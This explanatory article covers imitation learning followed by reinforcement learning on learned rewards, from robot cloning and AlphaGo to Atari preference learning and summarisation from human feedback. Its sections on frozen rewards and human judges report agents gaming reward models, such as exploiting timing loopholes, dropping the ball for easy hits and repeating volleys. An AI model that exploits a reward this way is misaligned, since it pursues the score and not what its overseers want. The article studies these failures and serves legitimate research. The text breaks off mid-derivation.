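# Imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning on a learned reward

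## Copying a demonstrator, then practising against a learned reward

Imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning is a two-stage method for training an AI system to do a task. The system first learns to copy recordings of people doing the task. It then makes its own attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Often no program can compute how well the task went, so the score comes from a second model trained on human judgements or other human data. Chatbots, game-playing programs and robots have all been trained with some version of this method. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, call it standard practice in fields from robotics to language.

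Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup and put it on a shelf, but it keeps missing the grasp. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve through practice, uses a similar example. The arm's *policy* is the rule that turns what its cameras and joint sensors register into the next motor command. A language model's policy turns the text so far into the next word. Policies today are mostly neural networks, and most of these give a probability to each possible action. The probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. A *rollout* is one attempt at the task from start to end.

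### Behavioural cloning

To teach the arm, a person steers it by remote control while a computer stores the camera images and the person's command at every moment. This recording is called a *demonstration*. *Behavioural cloning* is ordinary supervised learning on many demonstrations. For each recorded situation, the training program adjusts the network to make the demonstrator's action more probable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists Dean Pomerleau's 1988 work on autonomous driving among the classical applications of behavioural cloning.

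The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the demonstrator's action, averaged over all recorded pairs of situation and action in the dataset $D$:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

If the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, that moment adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, so training corrects the policy most strongly where it gave the demonstrator's action very little probability. When the situations are few enough to count, the policy with the lowest loss matches how often the demonstrator took each action in each situation. If the demonstrator turned the wrist left in seven of ten recorded visits to a situation, the cloned policy turns it left with probability 0.7.

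Language-model developers apply the same loss to each word and call the procedure supervised fine-tuning. Motor commands are continuous numbers, so engineers often minimise the squared distance to the demonstrator's command instead. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of several options. With either loss, the result is called the *cloned policy*.

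### Where copying falls short

Suppose the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of where any demonstrator held it. No recording covers that position, so the next command is partly a guess, and a bad guess moves the arm even further from the recorded positions. This is called *compounding error*. The training loss does not reflect it, because the loss only measures accuracy in situations the demonstrator reached.

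Small error rates add up quickly. If each step carries a 2% chance of a mistake from which the arm cannot recover, the chance of getting through 50 steps cleanly is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. Cutting the rate to 0.5% raises that to 78%, but over 200 steps it falls back to 37%. A policy can therefore look nearly perfect on held-out recordings and still fail most of the time. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the arm cannot recover. An arm that could notice a missed grasp and try again would lose only a few seconds.

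The classic theoretical bound follows from the same picture. A learner with an error rate of ε per step has T chances to make a mistake in a task of T steps, and a mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, which on average is about half the task. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most about εT²/2. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is a little over one step for a 50-step task and about 125 steps for a 500-step task, so a task ten times as long has a bound a hundred times as large. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake.

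Theorists disagree about how much of this is inherent in copying. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the log-probability loss needs no more demonstrations for long tasks than for short ones if the total reward at stake stays the same, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, and the family of candidate policies is not too complex. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between clone and demonstrator did not widen as the task got longer.

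Compounding error may be worse for robots, because a program can match a demonstrator's chess move exactly but can only approximate a motor command. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the error during execution, relative to the error on the demonstrations, grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps small disturbances on its own. This holds for every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone, as long as the resulting policy is a smooth function from situation to command, with at most some fixed random noise added. Committing to several commands at a time, using policies with richer randomness, and training on more varied demonstrations all help. The constructed problems are worst cases, though, and the walking robot of Foster and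 colleagues also had continuous actions. In the robot-learning experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding error had a large influence only at the smallest data scale, 100 demonstrations.

One remedy is to let the clone act and have an expert label each situation it gets into with the right action. The best-known version is the DAgger algorithm, which works but takes up the expert's time. Practice against a reward also exposes the policy to its own mistakes, but its attempts to recover are judged by a score instead of an expert. In *CLIFT* (2026), a humanoid robot running Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device model went from 70% to 98% success at inserting a cup after rounds of practice and retraining, with no new demonstrations. By the end, it would recover from a failed first insertion and succeed on the second try, which nobody had shown it.

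Copying also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes, and more accurate copying doesn't fix this. If the person at the controls tends to knock the cup before lifting it, a policy that also knocks the cup gets a lower loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the cup reached the shelf, and it gives no extra weight to the moments that decide the outcome. In DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), a project in which people gave instructions to simulated characters, the researchers criticised imitation for treating every moment as equally important. They also reported that their imitation-trained agents did not reliably take shortcuts or handle objects better than an average human player. Wagenmaker and colleagues restate a theorem that, given demonstrations but no information about reward, no method can in general improve on copying the recorded frequencies, so doing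 better requires some evidence about what counts as doing well.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning that evidence is a *reward*, a number that follows each action. For the arm it might be 1 at the moment the cup stands on the shelf and 0 at every other moment. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

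With a discount factor γ of 0.99, shelving the cup after 50 steps gives a return of 0.61, and after 100 steps only 0.37, so a policy with a high return also shelves the cup quickly.

A single 1 at the end of a long rollout does not reveal which of the 50 or 100 commands earned it. The *value function* $V(s)$ helps with this. It is the return to expect from situation $s$ onwards if the policy carries on as it is, and in practice engineers train another network to predict it. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the return to expect after taking that action, written $Q(s,a)$, and the value of the situation:

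$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the gripper is hovering over the cup and the value of that position is 0.6, roughly a 60% chance of success if we ignore the discount. If the arm turns its wrist and the new position has a value of 0.8, the turn has an advantage of about +0.2. If the arm instead bumps the cup and ends up in a position with a value of 0.3, that move has an advantage of about −0.3. We can calculate either advantage right after the move, long before the cup reaches the shelf or the floor.

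The basic way to use them is the *policy gradient*. Let the policy act, and then make each action it took more probable if its advantage was positive and less probable if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. As a formula, with $J$ for the expected return and the discount left out:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

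The left side is the direction in which to change the parameters so that the expected return rises fastest. The average on the right is over the policy's own rollouts. Gammelli and colleagues show that the physics of the cup and the table drops out of the calculation because it does not depend on the network's parameters, so we don't need a model of it. The simplest version of the method uses the whole return in place of the advantage. This is correct on average but very noisy, because a good wrist turn counts as a bad one if the rollout failed for some other reason.

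The policy gradient formula resembles the cloning loss because both stages push up log-probabilities of actions. Cloning uses the demonstrator's actions, all weighted equally, while the policy gradient uses the policy's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used this pair of updates. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. They then had a copy of the network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, weighting every move in a won game +1 and every move in a lost game −1. The practised copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source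 Go program, without looking ahead. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

AlphaGo's full program searches ahead through possible continuations, and it worked better when it used the clone to pick which moves to explore than when it used the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on the single best one.

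AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, followed in 2019. The version trained to imitate human play ranked above 84% of human players on the official server. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, the final version ranked above 99.8%, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

### When nobody can write the reward down

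The rules of Go and StarCraft determine who won, so developers could use the result as the main reward, and it measured exactly what they wanted. Most tasks have no such rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A reward for either task has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function. If the robot were simply rewarded for having fewer objects on the table that its camera could detect, it could learn to sweep everything onto the floor.

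People can usually tell whether a table is clean, and recognising good work is often easier than producing it (the *generation–verification gap*). But reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score every attempt. Researchers can instead collect a limited number of human judgements, train a *reward model* to predict them, and use that model to score the attempts. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. However, the learned reward can be wrong, and Luo and colleagues point out that on a robot, practice can reinforce an error in the scoring, which the arm then carries out on real hardware.

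Developers have trained such models on several kinds of evidence:

- A person looks at two attempts and picks the better one. This is a *preference comparison*.
- A person watches a recording and marks the moments where the system made obvious progress towards its goal, or an obvious mistake.
- A model learns from demonstrations to estimate how long the task still has to run from any given moment. An action that shortens the estimate earns a positive reward.
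- Somebody labels each finished attempt as a success or a failure, and a model learns to predict the label from earlier moments.
- Nobody judges anything, and the reward comes from the demonstrations alone. An algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour scores well. Scherer, Watson and Gruner (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, do this for cloned robot policies.

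Comparisons need some extra machinery, because a person's choice of one clip over another is not yet a number. The standard bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. The reward model gives each attempt a total score $R$, and the formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer attempt A to attempt B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

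Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo chess ratings work the same way in different units, with a lead of 230 points corresponding to a 79% chance of winning. Training then adjusts the reward model to lower the negative log-probability of the choices people made. This is the same loss used in cloning, with a judge's choice in place of a demonstrator's action. If the model predicts a 73% preference for clip A, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B.

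The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero for this reason. The formula also predicts near-certainty when the scores are far apart, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

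### Why the copying comes first

An arm with a freshly initialised network only twitches. If two clips show it twitching nowhere near the cup, a judge has almost nothing to compare, and a reward model trained on such clips learns only about twitching. Success labels are no better, because if every attempt scores 0, every advantage is also 0 and the policy gradient vanishes. DeepMind had the same problem with its simulated characters. Without an imitation phase, they moved at random and spoke nonsense, so people could hardly interact with them, let alone give them useful feedback.

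The AlphaStar experiments measured this. StarCraft offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and a game lasts thousands of steps, so random play almost never finds a working strategy. In a simplified version of the training, Vinyals and colleagues rated players on a scale where one that never acts gets 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent gets 418. Reinforcement learning with no human data reached 149, while the clone alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning that started from the clone reached only 1020, but this rose to 1400 when the researchers added a *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving its probabilities away from the clone's. Rewarding the program for following strategies sampled from human games raised the rating to 1540. So even with a perfectly reliable reward, most of the improvement over the clone depended on continuing to use the human data during practice.

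Cloning first is useful in practice but not logically necessary. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without demonstrations, using about an hour of human comparisons. A judge can see that some of a simple simulated body's clumsy movements are slightly closer to a flip than others, and simulated attempts are quick and easy to run. A physical arm with a cup in front of it has neither advantage.

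A clone that performs well can still be a poor starting point, because practice can only reinforce actions that the policy tries. Suppose the demonstrator rescues a slipping cup with a particular twist of the wrist, which is needed in one attempt out of 20. Ten demonstrations have a 60% chance of not containing the twist, and a clone that copies their frequencies too closely may then give it a probability of zero, so that no amount of practice would recover it. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that standard cloning can fail in this way when demonstrations are scarce. They train the first-stage policy to spread its probabilities more widely where there are few demonstrations. In their robot experiments, this made later reinforcement learning more effective without making the starting policy worse.

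## Atari games: demonstrations plus preferences between short clips

AlphaGo's reinforcement learning used the real result of each game, and Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model without demonstrations. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with a learned reward. They trained an agent to imitate a human player, then improved it by reinforcement learning, using a reward learned from comparisons of short video clips. The work came from DeepMind and OpenAI. Its networks were tiny and its scores unimpressive by current standards, but it is an early example of the whole method, and the paper describes every step. Atari games keep a score, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one. They covered the score on the screen so that the agent could not read it.

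### Cloning a player with Q-values

For the first stage, Ibarz and colleagues used the pretraining part of an algorithm from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017). In the original algorithm, the agent then trained with the real game score as its reward.

The policy in this algorithm is not a set of probabilities. A network looks at the last four frames and estimates the expected return $Q(s,a)$ for each of 18 joystick actions. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one. Q-learning trains the network by comparing neighbouring moments. The estimate for an action should equal the reward that followed it plus the best estimate at the next moment, slightly discounted:

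$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This goes wrong if the network only has demonstrations to learn from. The player took one action at each moment, so the estimates for the other 17 are guesses. The maximum picks out the most inflated guess, and training then passes it back to earlier moments. Hester and colleagues therefore added a *large-margin loss*, which keeps the demonstrator's action $a_E$ ranked highest:

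$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $\ell$ is 0 for the demonstrator's action and, in Ibarz and colleagues' version, 1 for every other action. Suppose the demonstrator jumped, and the network estimates 2.0 for jumping and 1.7 for moving left. With the margin added, moving left counts as 2.7, so the loss is 0.7. Training pushes the two estimates apart until jumping leads by at least 1, where the loss reaches zero. The loss doesn't fix the exact value of jumping, so the estimates can still serve as predictions of return once practice begins. When Hester and colleagues removed this loss in two games, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

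The same margin loss protects the copied behaviour during the second stage. The agent learns from its last million steps and from the demonstrations, which are never discarded and remain subject to the loss. Ibarz and colleagues used this loss in place of a KL penalty. It directly constrains the agent only in situations that the demonstrator reached.

The copying was fragile, though. When the researchers accidentally blanked out the score in slightly different places in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames, the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

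### The training loop

An expert game tester played each game between three and nine times, which comes to between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game. Training then went as follows:

1. The network trains on the demonstrations. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the useful guidance comes from the margin loss.
2. The clone plays the game, and a program cuts random clips of 25 steps from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
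3. An annotator looks at pairs of clips and picks the better one, marks them as equal, or marks them as impossible to compare. The researchers discard pairs of the last kind. The first batch has up to 500 pairs.
4. The reward model learns to predict these judgements through the Bradley–Terry formula, with a clip's score being the sum of the predicted rewards for its frames.
5. The network trains on the demonstrations a second time, now with more meaningful predicted rewards.
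6. The agent plays 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted reward. The annotator compares clips from this new play, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far. This step repeats 500 times.

The agent plays for 50 million steps in total, or about 39 days at normal speed. The full set of 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours and covers less than 1% of that play. The researchers also tried a half, a quarter and a sixth of this number. They asked for most of the comparisons early on, and the rate halved after five million steps.

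The stored steps contain no rewards. The current reward model scores each step whenever the agent learns from it, so a correction to the reward model also changes what the agent learns from old experience.

Some runs also used automatically labelled comparisons. A program paired each clip from the first batch with a random demonstration clip and labelled the demonstration as better. The first batch contained 500 pairs of clips, so this added 1,000 labels. These labels assume that the tester always plays better than the clone, which is a reasonable guess at the start of training in most games. Ibarz and colleagues noted that this resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, where a model learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for behaviour that the model classifies as the demonstrator's.

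Self-play fine-tuning takes a similar approach with language models. It trains the model to favour an expert-written response over its own, so it needs no preference labels. *IRIS* (2026) extends this method, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses it as a form of adversarial imitation.

### What the second stage added

In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points. The researchers ran each of these settings three times. The table gives average scores with the full budget of synthetic labels. The column for cloning alone and the last column, where the agent trained on the real score, come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same demonstrations in separate runs.

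| Game | Human player: average (best) | Cloning alone | Comparisons alone | Cloning, comparisons and automatic labels | Cloning, then real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 (19,844) | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 (79) | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 (803) | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 (99,320) | 5,903 | no figure given | 35,000 | 106,000 |
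| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 (34,900) | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 (0) | −20.4 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 (74,456) | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 (99,450) | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 (101,120) | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

The clones played most of these games very badly. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, the clone averaged −20.4. Hester and colleagues found that in most games the network could not fully reproduce the player's choices even on the demonstrations it was trained on. The second stage looks very good against such a weak starting point, with scores several times higher in most games. But the final agent still fell far short of the human player in Beam Rider, Montezuma's Revenge, Q*bert and Seaquest.

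Ibarz and colleagues give three counts of how often their method beat cloning. In the main comparison, it won in eight of nine games, all except Private Eye. The abstract gives the count as seven, which matches a later statement about runs with only about 1,000 comparisons. They also report that in six games the method won in every condition they tried. The counts are compatible if they refer to different label budgets and settings, but the researchers do not say so explicitly.

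Comparisons alone were enough in some games but useless in others. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that an untrained agent almost never earns any, so the annotator has almost nothing to compare. Demonstrations take the agent to places where the clips differ. Demonstrations also made a big difference in Hero and Q*bert. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single playthrough, helped a lot, and half worked about as well as the full set.

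In the other five games, demonstrations made no significant difference or hurt performance. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm sometimes mattered more. Christiano and colleagues used a policy-gradient method without demonstrations and scored about 10,000 in Beam Rider, more than twice the combined method's score. In Enduro, their method scored 0, while Q-learning from comparisons alone scored 1,600. The experiments are therefore good evidence for using demonstrations in games where points are hard to find, but much weaker evidence for using them in other games.

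The agent ended above human level in two games, Pong and Enduro. "Human level" here means the level of the one tester who supplied the demonstrations, who lost or drew every recorded game of Pong. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) counts a third game, Breakout, because the agent's average of 85 is above the tester's best score of 79. But Breakout scores varied a lot between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered how to tunnel behind the wall.

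### Where the two sources of data conflicted

Private Eye is the only game where adding comparisons to the demonstrations made the agent much worse than its clone. Cloning is hard to beat in this game, and the agents of Hester and colleagues did no better than pure imitation even when they learned from the real score. Most pairs of clips contain no points, so the comparisons carry little information, and a reward model trained on them can easily lead the agent away from good behaviour. The automatic labels fixed this, probably because they trained the reward model to prefer what the tester had done. They also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They did harm in Breakout because they marked the tester's play as better even though the tester never tunnelled behind the wall.

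In Enduro, a racing game, the demonstrations by contrast held the agent back. The tester was a poor driver and the agent soon surpassed the demonstrations, but the margin loss kept pulling it back towards them. It scored 1,600 with comparisons alone and only 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the margin loss during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the *Alignment Newsletter*, was somewhat surprised that the method favours demonstrations when they conflict with preferences, since people are probably more reliable as judges than as players. He suggested detecting such conflicts and following the preferences there. That seems sensible to try, but the system would first have to recognise when the demonstrator is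 at fault.

Seaquest exposed a limit of learning from comparisons. The player controls a submarine that has to surface for air, which the agent never learned to do. The researchers had replaced the signal that a game was over with a small penalty, and the agent could earn more by staying underwater and shooting than it lost to the penalty. Bringing rescued divers to the surface earns far more than shooting, but a comparison only records which clip was better. If one clip earns 10 points, the label is the same whether the other earns 11 or 100. The reward model can only learn the size of the gap from other comparisons, with clips that happen to fall in between.

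### Practising against a frozen reward

Ibarz and colleagues then tested what happens if the labelling stops. For each game, they froze the reward model from their best run with the full budget and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any of the nine games, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though having a finished reward model from the first step might be expected to make training easier.

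In those three games, the predicted reward kept climbing during training while the true score collapsed. This is *reward overoptimisation*, and here it came from loopholes in the reward model. The predicted rewards matched the true ones closely across 1,000 steps but less closely across 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if the model gives its reward just before the character picks up an object, an agent could collect the reward repeatedly by walking up to the object and backing away. The original agent had trained alongside the reward model, so if it started exploiting a loophole, the annotator soon saw clips of the behaviour and marked them as worse. The next update of the reward model then closed the loophole.

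Some exploitation also occurred in the original runs. The researchers saw periods when the predicted reward rose while the score dropped, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but the agents recovered. They found lasting exploitation only with the frozen models. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure a year earlier, when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. Some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

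A fixed reward can work. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* describes a method that learns a reward from 12 ranked demonstrations, with no later feedback on the agent's behaviour. Its agents beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, though they scored zero in Hero. The demonstrations were very weak, so beating them was much easier than matching the tester.

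Continued labelling works only if the annotator can recognise an exploit in a clip of under two seconds. The frozen models were almost certainly trained on synthetic labels, because the researchers picked the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. The synthetic annotator reads the score, so it always detects when a clever-looking move earned nothing, but a person may miss this. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that reproduces one of the frozen-reward plots, recommends feedback during training to counter this sort of exploitation, but still calls it "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

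### Synthetic and human judges

Synthetic labels make failures easier to diagnose. If the annotator is never wrong about the score, a bad result must mean that the reward model failed to learn from the comparisons or that the agent failed to maximise the predicted reward. The experiments show that a few thousand comparisons can carry enough information about a game's score to train an agent that plays far better than one trained only by imitation, but they provide much less evidence about whether people would supply that information.

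A referee for the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference worried that the synthetic annotator was simply helping the agent reconstruct the game's own reward. If so, the referee argued, the fair comparison would be with an agent given the real score. That agent, shown in the last column of the table, does better in seven of nine games. Ibarz and colleagues replied in their appendix that their agent had feedback on less than 1% of its steps, while the other agent had the score at every step. The same referee also asked whether annotators' time would be better spent recording more demonstrations. The researchers did not test this directly, but half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, so additional ones would probably have added little.

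Ibarz and colleagues also tested their method with human annotators, who were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Human labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in Beam Rider, similar results in most games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they seem to have judged partly by what looked like good play. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise deaths, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which left it stuck repeating pointless movements.

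Plain mistakes also played a part, as the contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs. When the researchers added errors at this rate to the synthetic labels, performance barely dropped in most games but fell more in Montezuma's Revenge. One could also argue that the contractors were right in some of their judgments, since many people would want a character that tries to stay alive. In that case, the agent learned part of what the contractors wanted, and the game score is the wrong measure of success.

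Human judges can be much less accurate than that. In the 2019 work on ranked demonstrations, online workers compared recordings of weak agents, with six votes per pair. The majority was right 88% of the time in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro, where the labels were too noisy for the agent to learn from. Recent results on simulated robots are more encouraging. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones, although on one walking dataset the score was 108 with synthetic labels and 91 with human ones. Tests with independent judges are still not routine. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains one system on the conflicting preferences of several people, used its own authors as the human labellers and reports that earlier work had done the same.

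## Summaries and instruction following: learning from human rankings

Because a game has a score, Ibarz and colleagues could replace most of their human judges with a program, but summaries have no such score. The usual substitute, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that ROUGE matched human judges' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from a cloned model, where guessing would give 50%. Once training had improved the summaries, the match fell to about 50%. The team therefore trained a reward model on human comparisons, and OpenAI later used the same steps to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions.

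OpenAI had already fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019, but the labellers favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the researchers thought these summaries were poor. For *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (NeurIPS, 2020), Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, collected the judgements in big batches and trained their labellers much more carefully. The conference's meta-reviewer found little technical novelty in the work but praised its strong results and the scale of its data and models.

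### Summarising Reddit posts

The demonstrations were free, because people who write a long post on Reddit often add a one- or two-sentence summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of one. They held back about 5% of the posts for testing. For the cloning stage, they trained GPT-3-style models of several sizes to reproduce the writers' summaries of the rest.

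Paid labellers then compared pairs of summaries. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, to expose ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. They then read the post, picked the better summary and recorded how confident they were. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons. The summaries came from the Reddit users, the clones, best-of-n selection and policies that had already gone through some reinforcement learning. As in the Atari work, the researchers trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

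These judgements are noisy. In one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. No reward model can predict a single judge's choice much better than that.

The reward model was a copy of the clone with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. The researchers trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, then shifted its scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged zero. Doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The larger, 6.7-billion-parameter version was good at detecting real errors. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person left or lied, it scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

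When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model also scored the better version higher only about two thirds of the time, while human judges chose it about three quarters of the time. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. This is probably because more than half of the training posts came from a forum about relationships, where people often do ask for advice.

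For the second stage, the researchers used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a version of the policy gradient. Each token counts as an action, and the reward model scores each summary once, when it is complete. PPO takes several small training steps on each batch of rollouts. It stops raising or lowering an action's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the policy took the action. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the policy too much. The value function was a separate network, initialised as a copy of the reward model. Each policy generated a million summaries during training.

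Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61% of the time over the Reddit users' own summaries, which the policy had first learned to imitate. None of the clones did better than the Reddit users, and one ten times as large as this policy was preferred only 43% of the time. The larger policy was preferred about 70% of the time. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, and correcting statistically for length lowered the figure to about 65%. At this size, length explains about a third of the gap between the trained policy and its clone.

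A test on news articles separates the two stages more clearly. Only the model in the fourth row of the table had trained on news summaries. Labellers rated overall quality from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary (models have 6.7 billion parameters) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, given example summaries in its prompt | 4.60 |
| Clone trained on Reddit summaries | 4.41 |
| The same clone after reinforcement learning on Reddit posts | 5.25 |
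| Clone trained on news summaries | 5.40 |
| The news site's own highlights | 5.54 |

Cloning on Reddit did not improve news summaries, but reinforcement learning on Reddit came close to matching a clone trained on news summaries. This suggests that the reward model had learned something fairly general about summaries. News is a strange test, though, because the first three sentences of an article, copied word for word, scored 6.23, higher than anything in the table. This was one reason the researchers had trained on Reddit.

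The gains required thousands of hours of labelling and, for the larger policy, about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair baseline would have used the same labelling time to collect high-quality demonstrations and trained a policy to imitate them. They could not afford to collect these demonstrations, so their results do not show that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing them.

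### The KL penalty and the policy it aims for

The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. Write $\pi_0$ for the clone, $\pi$ for the policy in training, $x$ for the post and $y$ for the summary. The full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which AlphaStar's training also used. It lowers the reward for a summary that has become more probable than it was under the clone. Stiennon and colleagues use it to stop the policy from settling on a single way of writing and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. When they weakened the penalty too far, the summaries got worse while the predicted reward kept rising.

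We can work out exactly which policy this reward favours. Averaged over the policy's own answers to one prompt, the logarithm becomes the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training therefore tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Now take the clone's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

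$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

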